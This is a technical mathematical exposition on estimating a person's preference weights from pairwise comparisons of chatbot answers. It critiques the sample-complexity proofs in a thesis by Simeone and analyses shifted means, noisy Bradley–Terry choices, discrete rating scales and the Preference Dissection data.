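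A learner can recognize this situation by how often the person picks the newer chatbot's answer. A perfectly consistent person picks it 97.7% of the time at m = 2 and 99.9% at m = 3. The learner then finds out from nearly every choice only that the newer chatbot is better, and not which features make it better.

Shuffling the order of the two answers makes the mean of x zero but doesn't help, because swapping two answers leaves their boundary line where it was and near-ties remain just as rare.

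A shift perpendicular to v*, however, is useful. For the person with weights (−0.6, 0.8), the newer chatbot's answers are then 4 units longer for every 3 units clearer, so this person likes the two chatbots equally on average. Near-ties are as common as without the shift, but the nearly tied answers differ more. A perpendicular shift of two standard deviations makes boundaries near v* 2.5 times as dense as they are with no shift.

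Simeone noticed in simulations that a non-zero mean biases where the constraints fall. One setting gives both features of the first option a mean of 3 and both features of the second a mean of 0, with variances of 0.1 and v* in the direction (1, 1). Here m is about 9.5, so near-ties are about 3·10¹⁹ times rarer than without the shift. Even after a thousand comparisons, the feasible arc would typically be about 140 degrees wide. Its midpoint would be close to v*, but only because v* points in the same direction as the shift. A person who cared only about the first feature would almost certainly make the same choices, and the estimate of their preferences would be 45 degrees off. With variances of 3 instead of 0.1, m is 1.7 and the shift raises the number of comparisons needed only about 4.5-fold.

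The averaging estimator also needs a correction. If x has mean μ, Stein's lemma gives

E[y x] = E[y] μ + c′ Σₓ v*

for a positive number c′, so the average is pulled toward or away from μ. Suppose the newer chatbot's answers are longer by one standard deviation and otherwise similar. For the person with weights (−0.6, 0.8) and isotropic variances, the average then converges to a vector 21 degrees from v*. Subtracting μ from every difference vector before averaging removes this bias.

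In the extreme case, one option in every comparison is better on every feature. Ge and colleagues use this case to prove that noise-free comparisons may never reveal the weights. Because they allow only non-negative weights, everyone picks the better option. A person who cares only about the first feature and one who cares only about the second give identical answers, although their weight vectors are √2 apart. No estimate can be closer than √2/2 to both, however many comparisons the learner collects. With normally distributed features, near-ties eventually occur, so the number of comparisons needed is finite but can be extremely large.

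Random answers can make learning possible here. If the person follows the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 and picks the better of two options 73% of the time, the utility gap between them is about 1. Each frequency gives one equation for the weights, and enough different pairs determine all of them. Ge and colleagues explain that the assumed noise model supplies this extra information. A learner who relies on it must assume that the model gives the right choice probabilities for large utility gaps as well as for near ties.

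For the same reason, a shifted mean increases the number of comparisons by a smaller factor for inconsistent people. With isotropic variances and a shift of m = 3 along v*, the Fisher information formula implies that a person with β = 0.5 needs 57% more comparisons, while a person with β = 20 needs 87 times as many.

### The importance-sampling argument in the thesis

Simeone's thesis handles the non-isotropic case without whitening. It compares the actual normal distribution G to an isotropic normal distribution Z, for which the number of comparisons is known. The thesis assumes that G "fully dominates" Z, meaning that their densities satisfy g(x) ≥ z(x) for every x. This is impossible unless the two distributions are identical. Both densities integrate to 1, so if one is higher in some places, it must be lower in others.

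The argument then uses importance sampling, which expresses a probability under one distribution as a weighted average under another. Applying Hölder's inequality to this average gives, for any event E and any α > 1,

P_G(E) ≥ P_Z(E)^(α/(α−1)) / R, with R = (∫ z(x)^α g(x)^(1−α) dx)^(1/(α−1)).

This inequality holds whenever the integral is finite, without the impossible assumption. *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (2026) proves the same bound in different notation, where ln R is the Rényi divergence of order α, a measure of how far apart two distributions are.

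Simeone concludes that the non-isotropic case adds a term to the isotropic sample complexity. That does not follow. Let E be the event that one comparison places a boundary in a given stretch of length φ/2 beside v*. In the isotropic case its probability is φ/2π, and ln(2/δ) divided by this probability gives the corrected bound for two features. Replacing the probability with the lower bound for G gives

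k ≥ R · (2π/φ)^(α/(α−1)) · ln(2/δ).

The constant R multiplies the count, and the exponent on 1/φ is greater than 1 for every finite α. With α = 2, the count grows as 1/φ² instead of 1/φ. For standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, the best choice of Z gives R = 6.5. At φ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is then about 95,000 comparisons, compared with 232 in the isotropic case.

Applying the inequality to all k comparisons at once would give a weaker bound. The integral for k independent comparisons is the kth power of the integral for one, so the lower bound on the probability of success would usually shrink exponentially as k grew.

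A smaller α lowers the divergence but raises the power α/(α−1), which weakens the bound. *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) describes this trade-off for an equivalent inequality. As α goes to infinity, the power falls to 1 and R approaches the largest value of z(x)/g(x).

This limit suggests a repair. Instead of assuming that g is at least as large as z, assume that z(x) ≤ M g(x) for every x and some number M. Integrating both sides over any event gives

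P_G(E) ≥ P_Z(E)/M.

Every stretch of the circle then receives at least 1/M of its isotropic share of boundaries, so the count is at most M times the isotropic one and still grows as 1/φ. When x has mean zero, the best isotropic distribution has variance λ_min, and M is the product of √(λᵢ/λ_min) over all n eigenvalues λᵢ of Σₓ. For two features this product equals √κ, so the repaired argument gives the same factor as whitening. With more features it can be far larger:

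| Standard deviations of the features | Density ratio M | Whitening factor √κ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| one at 1, nine at 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| five at 1, five at 0.1 | 100,000 | 10 |
| nine at 1, one at 0.1 | 1,000,000,000 | 10 |

No smaller M would work for all events, because the largest ratio of two densities equals the largest ratio of the probabilities they give to any event (*Contraction of Rényi Divergences for Discrete Channels*, 2026). But learning v* only requires comparisons that separate it from other vectors, and whitening gives the exact probability of those.

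The density ratio's one advantage is that it also covers shifted means. For two isotropic features with a shift of m = 2, the smallest possible M is about 57. This bound is valid, but the boundary density shows that the true factor is at most about 7.4.

### Random answers and the smallest eigenvalue

Whitening also works for Bradley–Terry answers. In the new coordinates, the person still follows the model, but with signal strength βσ, where σ is again the standard deviation of x·v*. The isotropic rates of Hsu and Mazumdar then apply with βσ in place of β and ε/√κ in place of ε. When the error falls as 1/√k, reducing it by a factor of √κ takes κ times as many comparisons, so uneven features can increase the required number of comparisons more when answers are random than when they are not.

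For a person with low signal strength, the number of comparisons needed to learn one weight depends mainly on how much that feature varies. If the features are uncorrelated, the information each comparison gives about a weight is about β²/4 times the feature's variance. Learning a weight to a given precision therefore takes about 100 times as many comparisons when the feature's standard deviation is 0.1 as when it is 1.

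Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a bound for the maximum likelihood estimator that does not require Gaussian features. Let θ̂ be the estimate of the whole vector βv*, with its length limited in advance, and let Q be the average of the matrices xxᵀ over the k comparisons. For any vector d, define the covariance norm

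‖d‖_Q = √(dᵀQd),

which is the root mean square of x·d over the comparisons. With d = θ̂ − βv*, it measures the typical error in the estimated log-odds of the person's choices. If Q is invertible, then with probability at least 1 − δ

‖θ̂ − βv*‖_Q ≤ (C/γ) √((n + ln(1/δ))/k).

Here γ is the slope of the logistic curve at T, the largest log-odds that the limits on the features and weights allow.

A small covariance norm doesn't guarantee accurate weights. If two answers never differ in politeness, a wrong weight on politeness changes none of the estimated log-odds. To convert the bound, let λ_min now be the smallest eigenvalue of Q. Then ‖d‖_Q is at least √λ_min · ‖d‖, and the direction of θ̂ is within about ε of v* if

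k ≥ C²(n + ln(1/δ))/(γ²β²λ_min ε²).

Ge and colleagues make the same conversion, and extend the covariance-norm bound to other answer curves that satisfy a curvature condition.

Zhu and colleagues treat the comparisons as given and use only the randomness in the person's answers, so their result also covers shifted means and whole-number ratings. Their bound includes the factor 1/γ², which is 91 at T = 2, about 22,600 at T = 5 and nearly 500 million at T = 10. For Gaussian features, the number of comparisons actually needed falls as people become more consistent, but the bound rises exponentially because the proof applies the smallest possible slope to every comparison, even to near-ties, where the slope is largest.

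When Q has no inverse or has a very small eigenvalue, Zhu and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity matrix to it. The bound then holds for any data, but in a direction that the comparisons barely cover, it restricts the preference vector little more than the limit already set on the vector's length.

Poor coverage can also mislead a learner that acts on its estimate. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four options where choosing the one with the highest estimated utility loses at least 0.1 in expected utility for any k > 1, because some options appear too rarely in the data for their estimates to be reliable. A "pessimistic" learner instead scores each option by the lowest utility consistent with a confidence region around θ̂, and its loss in the same example falls as 1/√k. A learner that can choose its own pairs can also improve coverage directly.

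### Comparisons that share items

The averaging estimator needs whitening when the features have unequal variances or are correlated, because for mean-zero Gaussian x the average converges to the direction of Σₓv* instead of v*. Without whitening, if the features had standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, the estimate for the person with weights (−0.6, 0.8) would be off by 52 degrees, and they would seem to care almost only about length.

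Kadıoğlu and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the average by the inverse of an estimated covariance matrix. They start with 2N items, such as chatbot answers. The person compares random pairs from the first N, and the learner estimates the covariance matrix from the features of the other N. The person doesn't have to compare items in the second group, and keeping the groups separate makes the estimated matrix independent of the person's choices.

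If one chatbot answer is unusually long, every comparison that includes it has an unusual length difference, so these comparisons are not independent. Kadıoğlu and colleagues point out that two earlier analyses of the problem hold only if each item appears in a single pair. Their own theorem allows repeated items. When the features are not isotropic, it requires on the order of

nN ln³N/(ε²λ_min)

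comparisons, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of one item's features. The required number of items also grows by a factor of 1/λ_min. Here ε is the error in the unscaled average, whose expected length shrinks as answers become noisier, so noisy answers require a smaller ε for the same angular error.

The factor N comes from the method of proof. One step requires every item to appear about equally often, which takes many comparisons per item. In the model of Kadıoğlu and colleagues, each pair and its answer are an independent draw once the items and their features are fixed, although they write that the choice of items still links the labels after the features are fixed. Because of this independence, the error splits into two parts. The average over k comparisons differs from the average over all possible pairs by order √(n/k) in whitened coordinates, and the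 average over all pairs differs from its expected value by order √(n/N). By this argument, n/(ε²λ_min) comparisons are enough, up to logarithmic factors, if the number of items is similar.

The synthetic experiments of Kadıoğlu and colleagues are consistent with this. They used Gaussian items with 10, 90 or 250 features and made 0 to 40% of the answers wrong. To bring the angle below 0.3 radians, or 17 degrees, the number of items had to grow in proportion to n and to 1/λ_min. With 2,500 items, the error fell as they added comparisons but barely changed beyond N ln N, or about 19,600. They conclude that the number of comparisons their theorem requires could probably be lowered.

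The plateau follows from the earlier variance formula for noise-free answers, 1/k + 2/(3N). At 19,600 comparisons, the second term makes up 84% of the variance, so unlimited further comparisons of the same items would reduce the error by only about 8%.

This limit applies to averaging, which relies on the irrelevant differences between items canceling out. With random answers, the maximum likelihood estimator does not rely on this cancellation. The covariance-norm bound requires independent answers but not independent difference vectors, so reusing items affects the bound only through Q. For ten features, eleven items can be enough to make Q invertible, and the error then keeps falling as the person makes more comparisons among them.

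## Rating scales: the precision that discrete features allow

With Gaussian features, a new comparison can always place a boundary closer to v* than the earlier ones did. Rating scales do not allow this because they produce only finitely many difference vectors. If a program rates each feature of a chatbot's answer in whole numbers from 0 to d, every entry of the difference vector x is a whole number between −d and d. With two features and d = 3, there are only 49 difference vectors, and noise-free answers to all of them still leave an arc of possible preference vectors.

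Such an arc is a cell, a set of preference vectors that no available comparison can distinguish. Once the feasible region has shrunk to the cell that contains v*, more answers cannot shrink it further, so the error stops falling.

Economists face the same limit in binary choice models, which explain yes-or-no decisions by a weighted sum of features. In *Binary Choice Models with Discrete Regressors*, Komarova (2009) notes that researchers usually assume at least one continuous feature, and that some never check whether their data include one. When every feature is discrete, the data give only upper and lower bounds on the weights. In the published version, Komarova (2013) derives the tightest possible bounds, mainly for a model that does not assume a shape for the answer curve. The limit therefore also applies to random answers if the learner assumes only that people pick the better option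 more than half the time.

### The cells of a 0-to-3 scale

For x = (1, −3), the boundary line passes through the point (3, 1), so it makes an angle of arctan(1/3), or 18.4 degrees, with the length axis. The boundaries for (0, 1), (1, −2), (2, −3) and (1, −1) are at 0, 26.6, 33.7 and 45 degrees. Reflecting these lines across the diagonal and the axes produces all the others.

There are only 16 lines, because x and −x share a line, as do (1, −1), (2, −2) and (3, −3). The lines cut the circle into 32 cells. Between 0 and 45 degrees, the cells are 18.4, 8.1, 7.1 and 11.3 degrees wide.

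The person's weight vector v* = (−0.6, 0.8), at 126.9 degrees, is in the cell from 123.7 to 135 degrees. The cell's midpoint, (−0.63, 0.77), is 2.5 degrees from v*, and more comparisons would not improve on this estimate. If v* is equally likely to point in any direction, the remaining error is 3.2 degrees on average and 9.2 degrees at worst.

### How many comparisons it takes to reach a cell

In Simeone's binomial model with d = 3 and success probability ½, a rating is like the number of heads in three tosses of a fair coin. The difference between two such ratings has the same distribution as the number of heads in six tosses, minus 3. It is 0 with probability 20/64, and each of the values ±1, ±2 and ±3 has probability 15/64, 6/64 and 1/64. Multiplying the probabilities for the two features gives the chance that a comparison produces each boundary:

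| Boundary | Difference vectors | Chance per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | (0, ±1), (0, ±2), (0, ±3) | 880/4096 = 21.5% |
| 18.4° | ±(1, −3) | 30/4096 = 0.73% |
| 26.6° | ±(1, −2) | 180/4096 = 4.4% |
| 33.7° | ±(2, −3) | 12/4096 = 0.29% |
| 45° | ±(1, −1), ±(2, −2), ±(3, −3) | 524/4096 = 12.8% |

To reach a cell, the learner needs both of the boundaries that enclose it. If these have chances p and q, the probability that at least one is still missing after k comparisons is

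(1 − p)^k + (1 − q)^k − (1 − p − q)^k.

The rarer boundary accounts for almost all of this. Reaching a 5% failure probability takes 408 comparisons for the two cells next to the 18.4-degree boundary and 1,022 for the two next to the 33.7-degree boundary.

Much of the progress comes early. With 95% probability, 67 comparisons are enough to show whether a vector between 0 and 45 degrees lies above or below 26.6 degrees. The remaining hundreds are needed only because one pair of answers is rare. After 1,022 comparisons with isotropic Gaussian features, the expected feasible arc would be 0.35 degrees wide, while the narrowest cell with these discrete features is 7.1 degrees wide.

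The waiting time changes when the two answers come from different sources. One of Simeone's simulations gives the first answer a success probability of 0.8 and the second 0.2, so the first usually scores higher on each feature. A person with v* at 40 degrees, who likes both features, then needs about 7,000 comparisons to reach their cell instead of 1,022. A person at −40 degrees, who likes the first feature and dislikes the second, needs only 28. As with Gaussian features, a shift in the mean helps when it leaves the person undecided between the two sources.

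### The widest cell

For any d, the widest cells lie next to the axes and have width arctan(1/d). By symmetry, we only need to consider angles between 0 and 45 degrees. The slopes of the boundaries there are the fractions from 0 to 1 with denominators up to d, which mathematicians call a Farey sequence.

Take two neighboring fractions a/b < a′/b′ in lowest terms. They have two properties:

- a′b − ab′ = 1.
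- b + b′ is at least d + 1. Otherwise (a + a′)/(b + b′), which lies between them, would also be on the list.

The formula for the tangent of a difference gives

tan(width) = (a′b − ab′)/(bb′ + aa′) = 1/(bb′ + aa′).

Since b and b′ are at least 1, the product (b − 1)(b′ − 1) cannot be negative, so bb′ is at least b + b′ − 1, which is at least d. So no cell is wider than arctan(1/d), and the cell between the neighbors 0/1 and 1/d has exactly this width.

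The people in these widest cells care almost only about one feature. Suppose length and clarity are each rated on a 0-to-10 scale, and the weight on clarity is less than a tenth of the weight on length. Even a 10-point advantage in clarity cannot outweigh one point of length. Clarity matters only when the lengths are equal, and in that case any positive weight on it leads to the same choice. A person whose weight on clarity is 1% of the weight on length therefore makes the same choices as someone for whom it is 9%.

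The midpoint of the cell containing v* is at most half the cell's width from v*. A scale from 0 to 5 is therefore fine enough for a worst-case error of 0.1 radians, and a scale from 0 to 50 is fine enough for 0.01 radians.

Whether the learner reaches a widest cell depends on how often extreme ratings occur. The table gives the number of comparisons needed to reach one with 95% probability, for binomial ratings with success probability ½ and for ratings that are equally likely to take any value on the scale.

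| Scale | Cells | Widest cell | Comparisons, binomial | Comparisons, equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 8 | 45° | 23 | 23 |
| 0 to 3 | 32 | 18.4° | 408 | 127 |
| 0 to 5 | 80 | 11.3° | 7,478 | 387 |
| 0 to 10 | 256 | 5.7° | 9.8 million | 2,192 |

The boundary at arctan(1/d) appears only when one answer scores 0 on a feature and the other scores d. For binomial ratings with d = 10, this happens for a given feature in one pair out of 524,288. After 1,000 comparisons on this scale, the feasible arc next to an axis is typically still 8 to 11 degrees wide, and more comparisons would still help. On the 0-to-3 scale, additional comparisons would soon stop helping.

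The limit remains when there are more features. With three features and d = 3, there are 145 boundary planes instead of 16 lines, so most cells are much smaller. But if one feature's weight is more than d times the sum of the others, that feature decides every comparison where the two options differ on it, so the cells next to its axis still contain vectors almost arctan(1/d) apart.

### Ties between different answers

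On the 0-to-3 scale with binomial ratings, two answers receive identical scores in 400/4096, or 9.8%, of comparisons, so Simeone's assumption that ties have probability zero fails. Answers with different scores also tie if v* lies exactly on a boundary. This happens on a 0-to-5 scale for the person with weights (−0.6, 0.8), because being three points clearer exactly offsets being four points longer.

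A reported tie is more informative than a choice. With two features, one tie between options with different scores fixes the line on which v* lies, and any answer that is not a tie shows which direction along that line is correct. *Random Set Quantile Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) makes this point about the maximum score estimator, which looks for the weights that agree with as many answers as possible. If the person prefers the first option in one comparison and is indifferent in another, the true weights must satisfy one inequality and one equation, but the estimator uses only the inequality.

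People forced to choose between two tied options may pick at random. In any finite sample, one option then usually wins slightly more often by chance, and the estimator treats this majority as a preference. *Sharp and Robust Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2023) works through an example with a single unknown parameter and boundaries at 0 and −1. The estimator converges to the correct cell, including its endpoints, unless the true parameter is 0 or −1, in which case it keeps fluctuating however large the sample is.

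### The Gaussian approximation in the thesis

Simeone does not count cells. Theorem 4.3 of the thesis replaces the binomial ratings with Gaussian ones and adds a correction for the replacement. For two features, it states that the feasible arc is at most φ wide with probability at least 1 − δ if

k ≥ ln(2/δ) / ln(1/(1 − φ/4π + 2Δ + I)).

Without Δ and I, this is the expression from which Simeone derived the bound for isotropic Gaussian features. If m is the success probability of the binomial ratings, the two corrections are

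Δ = 4√2/√(dm(1 − m)) and I ≤ (1/√2 + 1/(2√π))/√(dm(1 − m)).

The term Δ accounts for the error in the Gaussian approximation. A comparison of two options on two features involves four ratings. By the Berry–Esseen theorem, the cumulative probabilities of each rating differ from those of a normal variable by at most 1/√(dm(1 − m)). The boundary angle is the arctangent of the ratio of the two rating differences, and Simeone bounds the gradient of this function by √2. Δ is √2 times the sum of the four error bounds. It appears in the formula twice because a stretch of the circle has two ends.

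The term I is the probability that two answers have equal scores on the feature in the denominator, which leaves the ratio undefined. Most of these comparisons are useful, because a pair that differs on only one feature places a boundary on an axis, but Simeone treats them as discarded.

The formula requires the expression inside the logarithm, 1 − φ/4π + 2Δ + I, to be at most 1. At exactly 1 the required number of comparisons is infinite. For m = ½, the corrections add up to 24.6/√d, so φ must be greater than

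4π · 24.6/√d ≈ 309/√d.

An arc of π radians is half the circle, which a single answer already guarantees. The theorem guarantees this only when d is at least about 9,700. For φ = 0.1, the scale must have at least about 9.56 million points. At d = 38 million and δ = 0.05, the theorem gives 929 comparisons, about twice the number in the thesis for Gaussian features.

Δ is meant to bound the difference between two probabilities, which can never exceed 1, but on a 0-to-3 scale Δ is 6.5. The theorem therefore gives no information about the ratings it was designed for.

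A far smaller scale is enough. The proof requires a boundary within φ/2 of v* on both sides. Since no cell is wider than arctan(1/d), a scale from 0 to 20 makes this possible for every v* when φ = 0.1. Simeone attributes the lower limit on φ to a region of equivalent solutions around v*. That region is the cell containing v*, but its width shrinks as 1/d, while the theorem's limit shrinks only as 1/√d.

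### A false lemma and a better approximation

The step that produces Δ is also incorrect. According to Lemma 4 of the thesis, applying a function f to two random vectors with similar distributions gives two results whose cumulative probabilities differ by at most the gradient of f times the sum of the original errors. Dividing f by 100 divides the gradient, and therefore this bound, by 100. But the largest gap between the two cumulative curves stays the same, because only the units on the horizontal axis change, so the lemma cannot hold in general. The bound of √2 on the gradient also fails for the Gaussian ratings, because both of their differences can be arbitrarily close to zero.

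A direct argument avoids the lemma. A comparison places a boundary in a given stretch of length φ/2 when x points into one of two opposite wedges, each with an angle of φ/2. Replace the two entries of x with normal variables one at a time. Each entry is a sum of d independent terms, so the Berry–Esseen error is at most

e = 1/(2√(2dm(1 − m))).

Each replacement changes the probability of one wedge by at most e, so the two replacements change the probability of both wedges together by at most 4e. For m = ½ this is 2.8/√d. The chance that a comparison places a boundary in the stretch is then at least

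φ/2π − 2.8/√d.

This is positive if φ exceeds about 17.8/√d, and the union bound over the two sides of v* then gives a valid sample size. The scale now needs only 33 points, instead of 9,700, for the result to give any guarantee. For φ = 0.1, it needs about 31,600 points instead of 9.56 million.

That is still much more than 20, because boundaries are concentrated on a few lines, which limits any comparison with the uniform distribution. The line at 0 degrees alone has a probability of about 1/√(πd), where a uniform distribution gives it zero, so the approximation error can never be smaller than order 1/√d. A proof that uses only the size of this error can't rule out that the stretch next to v* contains no boundary, whereas listing the boundaries shows exactly where they are.

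Simeone extends Theorem 4.3 to n features with the same pairing argument as in the Gaussian case, so the extension has the same flaw.

### The Preference Dissection data

Simeone tested the method on data from *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (2024), in which Li, Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo to score 5,240 pairs of chatbot answers on 29 properties. The answers came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots. Most of the ratings are whole numbers from 0 (the answer does not have the property at all) to 3 (it fits the property perfectly). Length is a word count, and the three error properties are also counts. Some ratings are averages, such as how well an answer satisfies several constraints in the user's request. Human checkers agreed with 93% of the ratings they reviewed for the basic properties, such as politeness and clarity.

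Many of the ratings barely vary. The mean is 2.90 for harmlessness and 0.04 for informal expressions. With a mean of 0.04, at most 4% of answers can score 1 or more, so at most 8% of pairs can differ on that property. A difference of 2 or 3 points on such a property may never occur in the data.

Li and colleagues used a logistic regression to explain real choices by people and by 32 language models. They reduced each pair of ratings to +1, 0 or −1, depending on which answer scored higher. If the choices were noise-free, this reduction would lose a lot of precision. With two features, it turns a 0-to-3 scale into the equivalent of a 0-to-1 scale, where every cell is 45 degrees wide.

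Simeone used the ratings but not the users' choices. For each experiment, Simeone fixed a vector v* and computed which answer a person with exactly these weights would pick. One set of experiments measured the distance between v̂ and v* as comparisons accumulated, averaged over 100 random orderings of the data. The order affects how fast the feasible region shrinks but not the final region, which depends only on the complete set of answers. The distance was smaller with two features than with three. Ratings drawn from fitted binomial distributions produced curves similar to those from the real ratings.

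For the final test, Simeone chose eight vectors spread around the circle, estimated each from part of the data, and used the estimates to predict the choices in the rest. The baseline was a majority vote among 31 language models. The estimates predicted every choice correctly for all eight vectors, while the vote was right between 25% and 75% of the time.

The baseline is a weak comparison because the vote does not use the simulated person's answers. Reversing v* reverses every choice that is not a tie, so a vote that is right 70% of the time for one person is right about 30% of the time for someone with the opposite preferences. Averaged over the eight vectors, the vote's accuracy was 51.5%, close to a coin flip. The learner's perfect accuracy is also less surprising than it looks. Simeone attributes it to the small number of features and to the assumptions, which guarantee that some vector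 fits every answer.

### Perfect predictions from inaccurate weights

Every prediction was correct, even though the estimates were up to 0.38 away from v*, an angle of 22 degrees. With isotropic Gaussian features, an error of this size would make about 12% of predictions wrong.

The difference comes from the cells. The first three columns of the table reproduce Simeone's results. The last two, inferred from the first three, show the arc whose midpoint best matches each estimate. Angles are measured anticlockwise from the first feature's axis.

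| True vector v* | Estimate v̂ | Distance | Matching arc | Midpoint of the arc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.01) | (0.92, 0.38) | 0.38 | 0° to 45° | (0.92, 0.38) |
| (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | the point at 45° | (0.71, 0.71) |
| (0.01, 1) | (0.16, 0.99) | 0.15 | 71.6° to 90° | (0.16, 0.99) |
| (−0.7, 0.72) | (−0.59, 0.81) | 0.15 | 116.6° to 135° | (−0.58, 0.81) |
| (−1, 0.01) | (−0.92, 0.38) | 0.38 | 135° to 180° | (−0.92, 0.38) |
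| (−0.71, −0.71) | (−0.71, −0.71) | 0 | the point at 225° | (−0.71, −0.71) |
| (0.01, −1) | (0.2, −0.97) | 0.22 | 270° to 296.6° | (0.23, −0.97) |
| (0.72, −0.70) | (0.92, −0.38) | 0.37 | 315° to 360° | (0.92, −0.38) |

A full 0-to-3 scale would have boundaries at 18.4, 26.6 and 33.7 degrees, and the first estimate would be close to 9 degrees instead of 22.5. These boundaries require differences of 2 or 3 points on the second feature. The table is what we would expect if differences on the second feature are only −1, 0 or 1, while those on the first range from −3 to 3. This would fit a property that hardly varies, like several in Li and colleagues' data.

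The seventh row suggests that one more boundary was missing. If the training data had included the difference vector (3, 1), the arc would end at 288.4 degrees and the distance would be about 0.15, as in the third row. The reported distance of 0.22 matches an arc that ends at the next boundary, 296.6 degrees. The printed estimate has a length of 0.99 rather than 1, so its first coordinate may have been shortened from 0.23.

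The two exact estimates probably result from the way the thesis records ties. For v* = (0.71, 0.71), the vectors (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both give a utility gap of zero. Simeone records a tie as a choice of the first option, which requires x·v ≥ 0. The two comparisons therefore require v₁ − v₂ ≥ 0 and v₂ − v₁ ≥ 0, so the weights must be equal. The method recovers the vector exactly because v* lies on a boundary, a case that the thesis's assumptions exclude.

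For the person with v* = (1, 0.01), the answers show only that both weights are positive and that the second is smaller than the first. The estimate (0.92, 0.38) puts the second weight at 41% of the first, when it is actually 1%. This error does not affect the predictions as long as new pairs differ by at most one point on the second feature.

This error matters once the options change. Suppose a new chatbot writes answers that differ more on the second feature, and one comparison has x = (1, −3). The person's utility gap is 1 − 0.03 = 0.97, so they pick the first answer. The estimated gap is 0.92 − 1.14 = −0.22, which predicts the second. Testing on held-out pairs from the old data cannot reveal the error, because those pairs have the same narrow range of differences as the training pairs.

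## When discrete features still determine the direction

When every feature is discrete, noise-free answers reveal only which cell contains v*, and the cell can be wide. If every entry of x is +1 or −1, as in the earlier examples, a large enough first weight decides every answer. Plan and Vershynin point out that no number of answers can then distinguish (1, 0, 0, …) from (1, ½, 0, …), although these vectors are 27 degrees apart. Ai, Lapanowski and colleagues use (1, ½) and (1, −½) in *One-Bit Compressed Sensing with Non-Gaussian Measurements* (2012). These vectors are 53 degrees apart but give the same answers, so the answers don't even reveal the sign of the second weight.

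Comparisons are slightly more informative, because two options can agree on a feature. Suppose a program records only whether a chatbot's answer cites a source and whether it contains a list. Each entry of x is then −1, 0 or 1. If two answers differ only in whether they contain a list, the learner finds out whether the person likes lists, but not how much. The weights (1, 0.5) and (1, 0.3) are 9.9 degrees apart and always produce the same choices.

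The direction can't be recovered in the example because one weight outweighs the other, the answers are noise-free, and the person's choice always switches at a utility gap of zero. Changing any one of these conditions can make the direction recoverable, at least approximately.

### Many features and no dominant weight

With the two binary features above, each present in half of all answers, the averaging estimator converges to the direction (1, 0.5) for both people. The source decides every comparison in which the answers differ on it. The list decides only when the answers agree on the source, which is half the time. The average therefore measures how often each feature decides the choice, which here does not depend on the exact size of its weight.

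With many features, the probability that a feature decides the choice is nearly proportional to its weight. A feature with weight v decides the choice when the contributions of all the other features add up to between −v and v. If this sum is roughly normal and v is small compared with its spread, the probability is about 2v times the normal density at zero, so doubling the weight roughly doubles the probability. For example, if there are 100 binary features, each present in half of all answers, and fifty have weight 1 and fifty have weight 2, a feature with weight 2 decides the choice almost exactly twice as often as one with weight 1.

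For independent ±1 features, the Berry–Esseen theorem bounds the distance between the distribution of x·v* and a normal distribution by a constant times the sum of the |vⱼ|³. Because the squares of the weights vⱼ add up to 1, this sum is at most h, the largest |vⱼ|. So x·v* is close to normal when h is small.

This normal approximation works across features, so it can be accurate even if every feature is binary. The one in Simeone's thesis improves only as each rating scale gets more levels.

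Ai and colleagues turn this into an error bound. They assume that the features are independent, with the same symmetric distribution, variance 1 and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. The differences of binary features qualify after rescaling. To compare these features with Gaussian ones, they study the expected value of the average. For the averaging estimator and noise-free answers, their bound becomes

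‖v̂ − v*‖² ≤ C(√h + √((n + ln(1/δ))/k)),

where C depends on the distribution of the features. The second term shrinks as the person makes more comparisons, and the first does not. If chance reverses each answer with probability p, the first term stays the same and the second grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2p). (The paper prints this factor with 2 − p in place of 1 − 2p, apparently by mistake.)

The condition on the weights is very strict. *Non-Gaussian Hyperplane Tessellations and Robust One-Bit Compressed Sensing* (Dirksen and Mendelson, 2018) restates it as requiring the largest weight to be at most about ε⁴ for an error of ε. For ε = 0.1 this limit is 0.0001, and a vector of length 1 needs at least 100 million entries to meet it. The number of comparisons also grows as n/ε⁴, as in Plan and Vershynin's first analysis for Gaussian features.

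For random answers with a smooth answer curve, Ai and colleagues replace √h with a multiple of h. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.1 then requires about 10,000 features with similar weights. The factor multiplying h contains the curve's second and third derivatives, which grow as β² and β³ in the Bradley–Terry model, so the improvement shrinks as people answer more consistently.

The true error for a given vector can be far below the bound, which must also cover vectors with larger errors. For instance, if all weights are equal, every feature decides the choice equally often, so the average converges to v* exactly, even with few features.

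Rare features make the normal approximation worse. If a feature appears in 1% of answers, only about 2% of pairs differ on it, and the Berry–Esseen bound for a sum of such differences is five times as large as for features that appear in half of all answers. Ai and colleagues also prove a version with no condition on the weights, but it requires the features' own distribution to be close to normal in total variation. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Rating scales never meet this requirement, because a normal distribution gives probability zero to the set of possible ratings, which makes the total variation distance 1.

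Other estimators have a similar problem. In *A Unified Approach to Uniform Signal Recovery From Non-Linear Observations*, Genzel and Stollenwerk (2020) analyze least squares for a wide range of answer curves. With non-Gaussian features, their conditions include an extra term, the target mismatch, which depends on both the feature distribution and the answer curve.

### Random answers as a source of information

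As in the case where one option is better on every feature, inconsistent choices can make it possible to learn weights that can't be learned from noise-free choices. Under the Bradley–Terry model, we can estimate the log-odds x·w, where w = βv*, from the frequency of each choice.

Suppose w is (1, 0.5) for one person and (1, 0.3) for another. When two answers differ only in whether they cite a source, both people pick the one with the source 73% of the time. When two answers differ only in whether they contain a list, the first person picks the one with the list 62% of the time and the second person 57%. The learner needs about 1,100 of these list comparisons to tell the two frequencies apart with a 5% risk of error either way.

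The frequencies determine w if the difference vectors span the n-dimensional space. Here (1, 0) and (0, 1) are enough. For finite data, Chardon and colleagues state that the likelihood has at most one maximum if the difference vectors span the space. If the log-odds are also bounded, the covariance-norm bound implies that the required number of comparisons grows as n/ε². For the person with w = (1, 0.5) and random pairs of answers, the Fisher information implies a typical angular error of 0.1 after about 710 comparisons.

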